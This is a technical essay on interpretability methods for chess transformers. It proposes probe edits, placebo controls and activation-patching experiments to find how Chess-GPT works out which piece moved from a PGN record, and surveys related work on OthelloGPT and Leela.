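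This test could also reveal a shortcut. After "Nd2" with no extra letter, none of White's knights can stand on any of the six squares, unless one is pinned. The network could clear all six without working out which knight moved. Its components would then have high values of $d_k\cdot c$ for all six squares, but $S_c$ would be close to zero.

The game 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2 would expose this shortcut, because the shortcut would wrongly erase the pinned knight on c3. Rooks would be an easier test. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4 Nf6 5.O-O Be7 6.Re1, White's other rook is still on a1, behind three pieces, and clearing the whole rank would erase it.

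Researchers have projected component outputs onto board directions in OthelloGPT, but apparently no one has published the same test on a chess model trained on move records, using the squares that a move empties and fills. Mei comes closest by proposing an algorithm for how a PGN transformer computes its board. Researchers could use these projections to check whether the components behave as such an algorithm predicts.

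### Moving a knight before the network reads its move

A researcher could also change the square on which the network represents a knight, input the knight's next move, and check which square this empties in the network's representation. After 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nc3 Bf5, White's knights are on c3 and f3. The edit would subtract the probe direction for "knight on f3" and add the one for "knight on b3". A knight can reach d2 from either square. The input would then continue with "4.Nd2".

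The experiment needs a second continuation besides "4.Nd2", such as "4.e3", to show whether the knight on b3 remains when no knight moves. After "4.Nd2", b3 would be empty even if the network did not use the edit and rebuilt the board from the text.

| Board after 4.e3 | Board after 4.Nd2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knight on b3 | b3 empty | The network used the edited board |
| Knight on b3 | Knight still on b3 | It took the origin from the text |
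| Knight back on f3 | b3 and f3 empty | It rebuilt the board and ignored the edit |

The result in the first row would also fit a shortcut that clears every square the piece could have come from, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with rooks.

The edit must stop at the period in "4.", because if it continued through "Nd2", the probe would partly be reading the vector the researcher added. The change can then reach the "N", "d" and "2" only through attention. If the researcher edits the period after layer 5, only heads in layers 6 to 8 can pass the change on, which leaves few layers for finding the origin square and updating the board. Earlier edits would leave more layers, but they worked badly in Karvonen's single-layer tests. The researcher would probably have to edit several layers, at every position since "Nf3".

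No one seems to have published this test for a move-record model either. The nearest example is from Davis and colleagues. After 1.e4 d5, their network gave 75.8% of its probability to moving White's e4 pawn, which could capture on d5. They edited four squares at once to produce the board after 1.e4 e5, where that pawn is blocked. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. This shows that an edit can replace the effect of a whole move. But the network only had to choose White's next move, so the example doesn't show what happens to an edited board when the network reads another move.

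### Placebo directions and other controls

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows how easily a successful edit can mislead. It examines pins in a board-input model with 270 million parameters that plays without searching ahead. The study changed the model's activations using the average difference between activations with and without a pinned piece, which clearly altered the model's estimate of how good the position was.

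Two further checks weakened the conclusion that the network uses the pin direction to choose its moves. The first used a placebo direction, which represents a related concept that should not produce the same effect. Here the concept was a king in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, whether or not a piece is pinned between them. The two directions were nearly at right angles, yet an edit of the same size had a larger effect along the placebo direction than along the pin direction.

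The second check scored each possible move separately. The network's recommended move rarely changed, but its evaluation of the position often did. The best layer for the edit differed from the best layer for the probe, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version.

Karvonen's test avoids the second problem because it scores moves. But neither his edits nor those of Davis and colleagues had a placebo. Davis and colleagues used random vectors, which are a weaker control because a random direction probably has little to do with anything the network represents. The pin study lists random-direction controls among the kinds of evidence that can overstate an effect on behaviour.

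A placebo for the displaced-knight edit could move the c3 knight to a4 with the same strength as the main edit. Neither square is a knight's move from d2, so the network should still mark f3 as empty after "Nd2". If the placebo disturbed f3 as much as the main edit did, the main result would probably reflect general damage to the representation of knights.

Another placebo could put a bishop on b3 instead of a knight. Davis and colleagues found that a probe's column for "white knight" on a square is roughly the sum of separate columns for "white" and "knight", so the directions for a white bishop and a white knight on b3 probably overlap. If the network also emptied b3 after "Nd2" with a bishop there, it would be clearing the square without checking which kind of piece stood on it.

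The experiment should measure the network's moves as well as the probe readings. If the network treats b3 as empty after "Nd2", it should give some probability to moving the pawn from b2 to b3 later. The researcher should choose the layer and edit strength on one set of games, test them on another, and report how the other squares changed.

The choice of positions matters too. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* describes a head in Maia-3, a board-input model. Earlier causal tests had suggested that the head detects knight forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. Specially constructed positions showed that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. A test of the moving piece could go wrong in the same way if most of its knight moves started from b1 and g1.

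## Activation patching designed for the moving piece

Edits along board directions are only as good as the probe that supplies them. Activation patching avoids this dependence by copying an activation from the network's run on one game into its run on another, so it works even if nobody knows how the network encodes the information.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with two short texts about landmarks:

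1. Run the network on the clean text, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted text, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted text again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the third run for every activation of interest and compares the results on a common scale:

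$$\text{score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here *m* is some measurement of the output. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". For example, if *m* is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

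The choice of second text affects the results. Some researchers had created it by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. When Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another landmark did. They suspect that noise puts the network into unfamiliar states, and they recommend swapping in words of equal length. The chess equivalent is another legal game with the same number of characters.

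*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces of the network. The first step is to patch the whole residual stream at one position and layer. The next is to patch single heads and MLPs. Karvonen's 8-layer Chess-GPT has 64 heads and 8 MLPs. The last step is path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component. This could show whether a head that fetches "f3" passes it directly to the MLP that marks f3 as empty, or through another head first.

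This kind of search can miss components. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the name, but patching with word swaps and the logit difference detected only one of them.

### Two games with the same last move

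The tests below are proposals, and apparently no one has run them. The main one uses two games that end in the same written move:

| Game | Moves | White knights before 4.Nd2 | White knights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 game | 1.d4 d5 2.Nh3 a6 3.Nf4 b6 4.Nd2 | b1, f4 | d2, f4 |
| f3 game | 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 a6 3.Nc3 b6 4.Nd2 | c3, f3 | c3, d2 |

The two records have the same length and differ in only three characters. The text before the "h" of "Nh3" is identical in both, so with causal masking the activations there are too, and patching them can't change anything. That leaves 20 positions, from that "h" through the "2" of "Nd2". A board probe would read the result at the following space, after layer 6, where Karvonen's probe worked best. Patching the residual stream at each position before each of layers 1 to 6 takes 120 runs. The space has to stay unpatched, or the probe would just read the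 copied vector.

If a patch carried "origin b1" from the b1 game into the f3 game, the network would clear b1, which is already empty, and leave the knight on f3. The probe should then show white knights on c3, d2 and f3, one more than White has. Neither real game has a knight on f3 at this point, so a patch that simply copied the b1 game's board would leave f3 empty and move the c3 knight to f4.

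This helpful property makes the usual score unusable. Because f3 is empty at the end of both games, its clean and corrupted readings are almost the same, and the score would divide by their difference, which is close to zero. A third run can supply the missing reference for an occupied f3. In this run, the f3 game ends with 4.Na4 instead, so the c3 knight moves and the f3 knight stays. On the new scale, 0 means f3 looks as empty as it normally does after 4.Nd2, and 1 means it looks as occupied as it does after 4.Na4.

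A simpler pair of games uses pawn moves, 1.e3 a6 2.e4 and 1.d3 a6 2.e4. White's last move starts from e3 in the first game and from e2 in the second. If a patch carried "origin e3" into the second game, the probe should show a pawn still on e2 as well as the one on e4.

The pawn games differ by one character, so replacing that character's vector before the first layer turns one game exactly into the other. The knight games differ by three characters, and in the early layers the researcher would have to patch all three together. Changing only the "f" of "Nf3" to "h" produces 2.Nh3 a6 3.Nc3 b6 4.Nd2, where no knight can reach d2.

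Finding no effect in the pawn pair would mean little, though, because the network could clear both e2 and e3 whenever a white pawn advances to e4, without computing which square the pawn left. This shortcut works unless White has doubled pawns on the file.

### Keeping the other pieces out of the result

Before 4.Nd2, the boards in the knight pair differ on b1, c3, f3 and f4. A patch that leaves the knight on f3 might therefore carry the location of a knight on b1, not the decision that this knight moved. In that case, a later layer would choose between the candidates.

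The patch might also carry no useful information. The component may normally help to empty f3, and overwriting it with almost anything could stop that. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between showing that an activation is necessary for a behaviour and showing that it is sufficient. A knight left on f3 shows only that the overwritten activation was needed to remove it. The output can't show whether the network now treats b1 as the origin, because the f3 game has no knight on b1 to remove.

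One control is to patch from a game where the moving knight also comes from f3 but the other knight stands on a3 instead of c3, such as 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 a6 3.Na3 b6 4.Nd2. Patching from this game into the f3 game should leave f3 empty. If the knight stays on f3 here too, the patch is probably just damaging the update.

The second knight can also end up on the same square in both games. If both continue 4.Nxd5 h6 5.Nd2 instead of 4.Nd2, the f4 knight captures on d5 in one game and the c3 knight does in the other. The boards then differ only on b1 and f3 before 5.Nd2, and are identical after it. A patch could still carry traces of the d5 knight's route, but it would no longer carry a difference in that knight's position.

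To see the network empty the wrong square, one needs a game in which both possible origins are occupied. With knights this is difficult, because PGN then adds a letter unless one knight is pinned. Doubled pawns work better, since the front pawn blocks the one behind it and the notation stays the same. Consider these games:

- 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.g3 Nd5 3.Bg2 Nc3 4.dxc3 a6 5.e4, where the last move starts from e2.
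- 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.g3 Nd5 3.Bg2 Ne3 4.dxe3 a6 5.e4, where it starts from e3 and another pawn remains on e2.

The researcher would patch from the game with 4.dxc3 into the game with 4.dxe3. The possible results look different on three squares:

| What the patch does | e2 | e3 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pawn | Empty | Empty |
| Carries "origin e2" | Empty | Pawn | Empty |
| Copies the other game's board | Empty | Empty | Pawn |
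| Stops the update | Pawn | Pawn | Empty |

An empty e2 and a pawn on e3 would be much stronger evidence than a knight left on f3. Even then, the patched component might only have copied the choice, so finding where the choice first appears would require patching lower layers and earlier characters.

All these games are odd, and Chess-GPT has probably seen few like them. Before patching, the researcher should check that the probe reads both boards correctly in the normal runs. The researcher would then need to repeat the tests on many pairs from ordinary games.

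### Checking the next move

A changed probe reading matters more if the network's predicted moves also change. After 4.Nd2 in the f3 game, the text can continue "e6 5.N". White's real knights, on c3 and d2, can't move to the g- or h-file, but a knight on f3 could go to g1, g5 or h4. The probability of "g" or "h" as the next character should be close to zero in the normal run and rise if the patched network still represents a knight on f3.

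The doubled pawns offer a similar check. If the game with 4.dxe3 continues "b6 6.e", the pawn left on e2 can normally advance, so "e3" is legal. If the patch has emptied e2 and left a pawn on e3, the probability of "3" should fall.

The patched network may return to the correct moves even if the probe showed the wrong board one character after "Nd2". At characters after the patch, the network can still attend to the unpatched earlier moves and work out the board again. Running the probe at every character of Black's reply would show when the wrong board disappears.

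### What step-by-step updating and reading back predict

The knight pair could also help distinguish the two main explanations of how Chess-GPT gets its board. If the model updates its board step by step, the "2" of "Nd2" has to use a board computed after Black's third move, so patching the position that holds this board should change the result. If the model reads back instead, the "2" gets its information directly from the characters of White's earlier knight moves.

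| Position patched | Step-by-step updating | Reading back |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of White's second and third moves, early layers | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| The same positions, middle layers | No effect once a later board has replaced theirs | Strong effect until the "2" has fetched the moves |
| Characters from "b6" to the period in "4.", middle layers | Strong effect at the position holding the board | Little or no effect |
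| The "2" of "Nd2", later layers | Strong effect | Strong effect |

The period in "4." is an especially informative place to patch. Karvonen's probes read an accurate board at periods, because the network needs one there to predict White's next move. But the network may not use that board again. If replacing it has no effect at "Nd2", the board the probe found plays no part in the next update.

The game is rather short for this purpose, because eight layers could in principle process its seven single moves one by one. The researcher could insert the same ten quiet moves in both games before the final knight move. Under step-by-step updating, the difference between the games would have to pass through each inserted move, one layer higher each time, and the network would run out of layers. If the network instead reads back to earlier moves directly, the inserted moves should matter little,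 and the "2" should receive the information at about the same layer as before.

Real results may fall between these patterns, since a network could combine the two methods, as OthelloGPT seems to do.

### A case where patching separated the candidates

Researchers have already used patching to separate such explanations on a simpler task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each permutation, or rearrangement, in a list. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations and used 90% for training. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small general language model.

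The patching test uses two lists that differ only in the first rearrangement. Prefix patching then replaces the activations at one layer for every position up to some point in the list. If this restores the clean answer, the information about the first rearrangement is still in the replaced part. If it doesn't, that information has already moved to later positions.

Moving the end of the replaced part shows how far the information has travelled at each depth. Li and colleagues worked out what four algorithms would produce:

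| Algorithm | What happens in the layers | How the information travels |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer applies one more rearrangement | One position further per layer |
| Parallel | A fixed number of layers combines the whole list | One jump to the end |
| Associative | Neighbouring rearrangements merge into pairs, then fours, then eights | Twice as far with each layer |
| Parity-associative | An early step finds whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and merging finds the rest | Parity jumps early and the rest doubles in distance |

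The trained models matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of a fully parallel method. Linear probing results were consistent with the patching results. Every model with the associative patching pattern also had the associative probe pattern, in which the share of correctly decoded states grew roughly exponentially with depth.

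Even models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different algorithms. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had first been trained on general text and the parity-associative one otherwise. Karvonen's two Chess-GPT networks might therefore compute the board in different ways, so a result for one would need to be repeated on the other.

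Li and colleagues stress that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given algorithm. The real mechanism may depend on features missing from all four descriptions.

Their result also doesn't carry over directly to Chess-GPT. A model can combine two rearrangements without computing the current order, but the effect of "Nd2" depends on where the knights are. The permutation models were trained directly on the correct state after every step, while Chess-GPT was trained only to predict text.

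The transformers in *Chess-World-Model* could serve as an intermediate case. They output the board directly, so a researcher could measure a patch's effect without a probe. Because their input includes every origin square, such a study could show how a transformer combines moves, but not how it finds a missing origin.

The parity result is a reason to check the knight games further. A knight changes the colour of its square with every move, so the knight that reached d2, a dark square, must have come from a light one. The destinations in the text are also enough to work out how many of White's knights are on light squares, as long as none has been lost. In both knight games, White has one knight on each colour just before the last move, so a network could rule out the wrong knight by colour alone. Other test pairs should have both knights on the same colour before that move.

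### Patching in chess models that receive the board

The best-known patching experiment on a chess network tests whether the network considers future moves, rather than where it works out which piece moved. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied Leela on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the position before these moves.

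For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They looked for changes that made Leela rate the winning move as bad but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the corrupted position into the normal one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell.

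In the middle layers, the square where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching this square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

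Jenner and colleagues also patched each attention head separately, and one in layer 12 stood out. It often moves information from the landing square of the player's second move back to the landing square of the first. Setting only the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe with a similar structure predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a random network.

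Leela also has heads that could help find a moving piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 of its 360 heads that mostly attend to squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. A move-record model could use the same geometry to match "Nd2" with earlier knight moves. But Leela's input already marks which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, while Chess-GPT has to learn this from text.

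Later studies show that results like these depend heavily on the kind of position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz extended the patching to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. The head in layer 12 had its largest effect in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Patching single heads had no strong effect in puzzles where all three moves go to different squares. A study of the moving piece should likewise separate knights from rooks and quiet moves from captures.

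*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles where the solution appears in one of Leela's intermediate layers but the final output is a different move. Patching showed the same look-ahead pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Countering the network's bias toward safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. A network can thus compute something correctly without using it in its output, which is a reason to compare move probabilities with probe readings in the knight test as well.

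The layer where a computation happens can also shift within a single network. Maia-3, a board-input model, also takes a player's rating as input and imitates play at that level. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the important heads rose by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, depending on the piece. Litman used ablation instead of patching, but the result suggests that averaging the layer of an effect over very different games could be misleading.

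Other work from 2026 studies models that are given the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes internal features that carry information about a bishop to the squares it controls. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) finds, using only probes, that future moves can be read from inside an image model that draws its next move.

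None of these experiments answers the question about the missing origin square, because the networks are given the board. The original Leela also received earlier positions, from which it could have identified the piece that had just moved. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to work without them, because corrupting a whole history for patching would have been much harder. Cruz also found that patching the squares where future moves start had negligible effects compared with patching the squares where they land.

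Their way of choosing corrupted positions could still help with Chess-GPT. A researcher could replace the weaker network with a table of the most common origin square for each written move. The best pairs of games would be those where the table gives the same origin square for both, but the moving piece actually comes from different squares.

No published study, including those from 2026, seems to have used activation patching to follow the moving piece through a move-record chess model. Mei's proposed algorithm is an obvious one to test this way, since it should predict which patches change the board and at which layers.

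## Why no small set of components may explain the update

A researcher who runs the knight tests on Chess-GPT may find that dozens of components each change the result a little and none changes it much. This could happen even if the tests are sound, because the computation may be spread over many components, or other components may compensate when one is missing. Researchers have found both in related networks.

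### Many narrow rules

OthelloGPT is the clearest example. The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) describes a team's attempt to work out how that network computes the state of its board. According to a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the team starts with one square at one move of one game, traces which components wrote the square's state, and then checks whether those components do the same in other games.

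Whether a square is empty was the easier question. For the square just played, the token and a dedicated neuron in the first layer's MLP write "not empty". For earlier moves, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the information through attention heads in the first layer. One head brings forward the square played one move ago, and another brings forward the square played two moves ago. The team found this mechanism in 50 test games, but only assumed that other heads handle the older moves.

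Colour is harder because discs change sides. The team worked out one rule in detail. If a player has just put a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a second-layer neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is reasonable because a disc on A4 often captures along that line. A first-layer neuron suppresses the rule unless B4 appears earlier in the record, and three attention heads supply that information. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

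The rule is also often wrong, because it checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not which player's pieces are on them. Later layers correct its errors. The probe readings are consistent with this, since the network's estimate for a square often rises and falls over the first five layers before it settles. Some of that movement may come from the measurement, because the team applied a probe trained on a later layer to every layer.

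Choosing legal moves looks similar. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The team searched the fifth to seventh layers for neurons that respond to patterns for a single move. These neurons identified 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% with a score above 0.9.

jylin04 concludes that the network probably uses a bag of independent heuristics, though the team could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. One worked-out rule is thin evidence for how the whole board comes about, and a later test of a similar idea failed. The bachelor's thesis described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defined a family of rules for flipping discs. Each rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip. The author assigned neurons to rules by comparing their activations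 over 10,000 games. For each test move, he or she then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced all others with their averages.

If those neurons computed which discs flip, the probe should have shown nearly the same discs flipped as in the normal run. It did no better than when the author averaged out every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons stayed active anyway. The author counts this as mild evidence against interpretable rules, but warns that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code may contain a bug. Another explanation is that the rules correct one another's errors, so keeping only the neurons expected to respond also removes those that normally make the corrections.

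### Whether a list of rules can be an algorithm

A long list of local checks may still be an efficient algorithm. Adding two binary numbers is a good comparison. The school method works from right to left and carries as it goes, so it takes one step per digit. A circuit can compute every carry at once instead. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the digits at position *k*, counted from the right, the carry into position *i* is

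$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j\wedge b_j\wedge\bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k\vee b_k)\Big)$$

This means a carry arrives at *i* if both digits are 1 at some position *j* to its right and at least one digit is 1 at every position in between. For 32-digit numbers, this one-line formula expands into hundreds of separate checks, and someone inspecting them one at a time wouldn't recognize them as addition.

A transformer is under the same pressure to work in parallel, because it has too few layers to update the board one move at a time. For OthelloGPT, it therefore matters whether a short description can generate its rules. If the rule for A4, B4 and C4 has a counterpart for every other line on the board, the network has stored many copies of one procedure. But if each line has its own odd collection of conditions, the rules have no shorter description. The team worked through only one example, which isn't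 enough to tell which is the case.

In chess, a rule of this kind might mark f3 as empty if the latest move is "Nd2", "Nf3" occurs earlier, and no knight has left f3 since. Counting every starting square on an empty board, there are 336 possible knight moves and 3,332 possible moves for kings, queens, rooks and bishops together. One rule per move for each player makes 7,336 rules. Karvonen's 8-layer network has 16,384 MLP neurons if its MLPs have the standard width, which is enough for one neuron per rule. However, blocked lines and pins would need more conditions, and having enough neurons for these rules isn't evidence that the network learned them.

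Narrow rules may be even more useful to Chess-GPT than to OthelloGPT, because Chess-GPT could learn the habits of human players, while OthelloGPT trained on random legal games, where habits are of little use. But none of the rules found in OthelloGPT has to recover an origin square. Apparently no one has searched a move-record chess model for neurons that carry out such rules.

### When other components make up for a missing one

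Suppose a researcher removes a head and the probe still shows f3 empty after "Nd2". The head may be irrelevant, or a second head may have the same effect, either all along or only once the first is removed. A test that removes one head at a time can easily miss this redundancy.

Suppose the probe's score for "f3 is empty" starts at −3 because the earlier "Nf3" suggests a knight is there. In the first version, heads A and B each add 6. In the second, A adds 6, and B adds 6 only when A is missing. The logistic function turns each score into a probability.

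| Heads removed | Two equal heads | Main head A and backup B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (99.99%) | 3 (95%) |
| A | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |
| B | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |
| A and B | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) |

Removing either head alone causes a drop of at most five percentage points, but removing both reverses the answer. The backup head is especially hard to find because it contributes nothing in normal play, so a calculation that splits the probe's reading among the components would also assign it zero.

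The researcher can tell the two versions apart by removing A while holding B at its value from the normal run. If B is a backup, it can't react, and the score falls to −3. If A and B are equal heads, the score stays at 3 because B was already contributing. Testing every pair is another option for heads, since the 64 heads in the smaller Chess-GPT form only 2,016 pairs, while its 16,384 neurons would form about 134 million.

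*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines a model that takes the board as input. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, supported by a bishop on d3, and the model gives this move a probability of 28.75%. The study found three internal features, at different depths, that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the probability only to 23.35%.

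The study attributes the small drop to similar features spread over several layers. The three features write in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. When the researchers subtracted twice what the features add, the probability fell to 0.7%. This goes further than removing the bishop's support, so the result shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not that these three features normally supply most of the signal.

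Small effects can still be informative if they are specific. In jylin04's study, removing a single neuron for a disc pattern in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, removing such neurons raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it, and a researcher who looked only for components that raise it would have missed them.

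### Components that serve many squares

Real neurons and heads often have several functions, though the discussion so far has assumed that each has one. For example, judging by its weights, one neuron in the Othello thesis responds to a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 whenever the disc captures along the diagonal as far as C2. If a similar neuron in Chess-GPT helped with both knight moves to d2 and rook moves to e1, removing it would damage both, and you couldn't tell from either result what the neuron does.

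Chess-GPT has to pack its information more tightly than a board-input model. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for board-input models with one token per square, so that each token can specialise in its own square instead of representing the whole board. Leela's network uses this layout, with 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Chess-GPT has to fit all 64 squares, along with whatever it needs to predict the text, into the single vector of 512 numbers at the current character.

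Sparse autoencoders try to undo this packing, but they describe what the network represents at one point and not how it got there. A transcoder goes further. It receives the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

Here *x* is the MLP's input and *z* is a long list of feature activations. TopK keeps only the *K* largest activations, and the second step adds up the output vectors for those active features, one per feature. For any given input, a researcher can then replace the MLP's thousands of overlapping neurons with a few features.

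Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does the same for attention heads. Each of its features moves a single number from one position to another:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\,(w_V\cdot x_j)$$

A Lorsa feature's activation at position *i* is a sum over source positions *j*, so one can see how much each source position contributed. In Chess-GPT, if a feature's activation at the "2" of "Nd2" came mostly from the "3" of "Nf3", it would be a good candidate for a feature that finds the moving piece.

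*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applied both methods to BT4, a 15-layer version of Leela. The researchers trained 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features for every layer, with 30 of each active per square. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73, and the network's original MLP neurons 2.05.

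Many features have simple descriptions, such as an opponent's knight or the squares that one's own bishop can reach. One Lorsa feature carries information from a player's knight to squares a knight's move away. It was active only on such squares, but on just 61.3% of them. A feature in the last layer marks the square that the network's preferred move starts from. It was right 88.0% of the time when active but covered only 1.7% of cases. Other features must mark the rest, so even in a network that takes the board as input, no single feature represents something as simple as "the piece on this square will move".

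The network also uses mostly different features for different moves. For each position, the researchers listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, averaged 7%. It rose to 14% when both moves started from the same square. An explanation of one move may therefore apply to few others.

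The reliability of such an account depends on how well the replacements imitate the original. For every module in BT4, the average size of the error was less than 30% of the average size of the output. The replacements each explained more than 60% of the output's variance, which leaves nearly 40% unexplained at the lower end. Lorsa did worst in the middle layers. These figures also come from testing each replacement separately. If all 30 were used at once, the later ones would receive input that the earlier ones had distorted.

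The study notes that it covers only one network, though its method should in principle work on any transformer. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on Chess-GPT and on UCI models, where edits along the resulting directions had almost no effect. Apparently no one has published transcoders or Lorsa features for a chess model that reads a record of moves. Such features would be harder to interpret than those in BT4, because a feature in Chess-GPT activates at a character in the text rather than at a square on the board.

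### A formal limit on tracking chess

There may also be no complete method to find. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the theory of circuits to study which tracking problems a network can solve for inputs of any length. Earlier work had placed transformers in TC⁰, a class containing the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

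A second class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the length. One of its hardest problems is to find where the first of five balls in a row ends up after a listed series of rearrangements. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for lists of every length.

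Merrill and colleagues show that tracking chess moves is at least as hard as solving this puzzle. Their proof places a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. It then translates each rearrangement of the balls into a fixed series of chess moves that rearranges these five pieces in the same way. Anyone who can work out the final board can solve the puzzle by checking whether the rook is back on a8.

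The result is weaker for Chess-GPT, which reads standard algebraic notation (SAN), because the proof uses moves written as source and target squares, as in UCI. According to a footnote, SAN may make tracking easier. In the proof's example, the UCI move "a8a7" doesn't reveal whether the rook or a queen has moved. SAN would give "Ra7" for the rook, so the last rook move in the text would show where the rook is. But SAN usually omits the origin square, and the paper doesn't establish whether that makes the problem equally hard.

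The proof also requires games of unlimited length, so it leaves out the draw rules that would end a real game after a long run of moves without a capture or pawn move. Chess-GPT reads at most 1,023 characters. For any fixed maximum length, some network with a fixed number of layers can track every game correctly, though it might need an enormous number of neurons. The theorem therefore can't show that Chess-GPT's board must be wrong in any game short enough for it to read.

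If a researcher extracts a procedure from a fixed-depth UCI model and claims that it tracks games of every length, then either the claim is wrong, TC⁰ equals NC¹, or the theorem's assumptions about numerical precision don't hold. Researchers should expect to find a procedure that works only up to some game length, perhaps helped by rules that work only in familiar positions.

### Human games, random games and long games

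The formal limit has little visible effect on ordinary games, as the results of Toshniwal and colleagues already suggested. *Chess-World-Model* measures more precisely where tracking breaks down. It trained four kinds of network on 10 million Lichess games, with the correct state as the target after every move, and tested them on three sets of 10,000 games. The first set contains human games, averaging 69 single moves. The second contains games of random legal moves, averaging 328. The third contains random games cut to the lengths of the human ones.

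The table compares the transformer with Mamba-3, a recurrent network. The figures are the percentages of states in which every label was right.

| Layers | Network | Human games | Random, same lengths | Random, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformer | 26.7 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Mamba-3 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Transformer | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Mamba-3 | 98.1 | 81.6 | 33.3 |
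| 4 | Transformer | 99.9 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
| 4 | Mamba-3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 68.8 |
| 6 | Transformer | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 | Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 81.1 |

The transformer needs about four layers to do well on human games, which fits the idea that shallower versions have too few sequential steps. But the deeper versions were also wider, with 3 million parameters at one layer and 37 million at six, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth.

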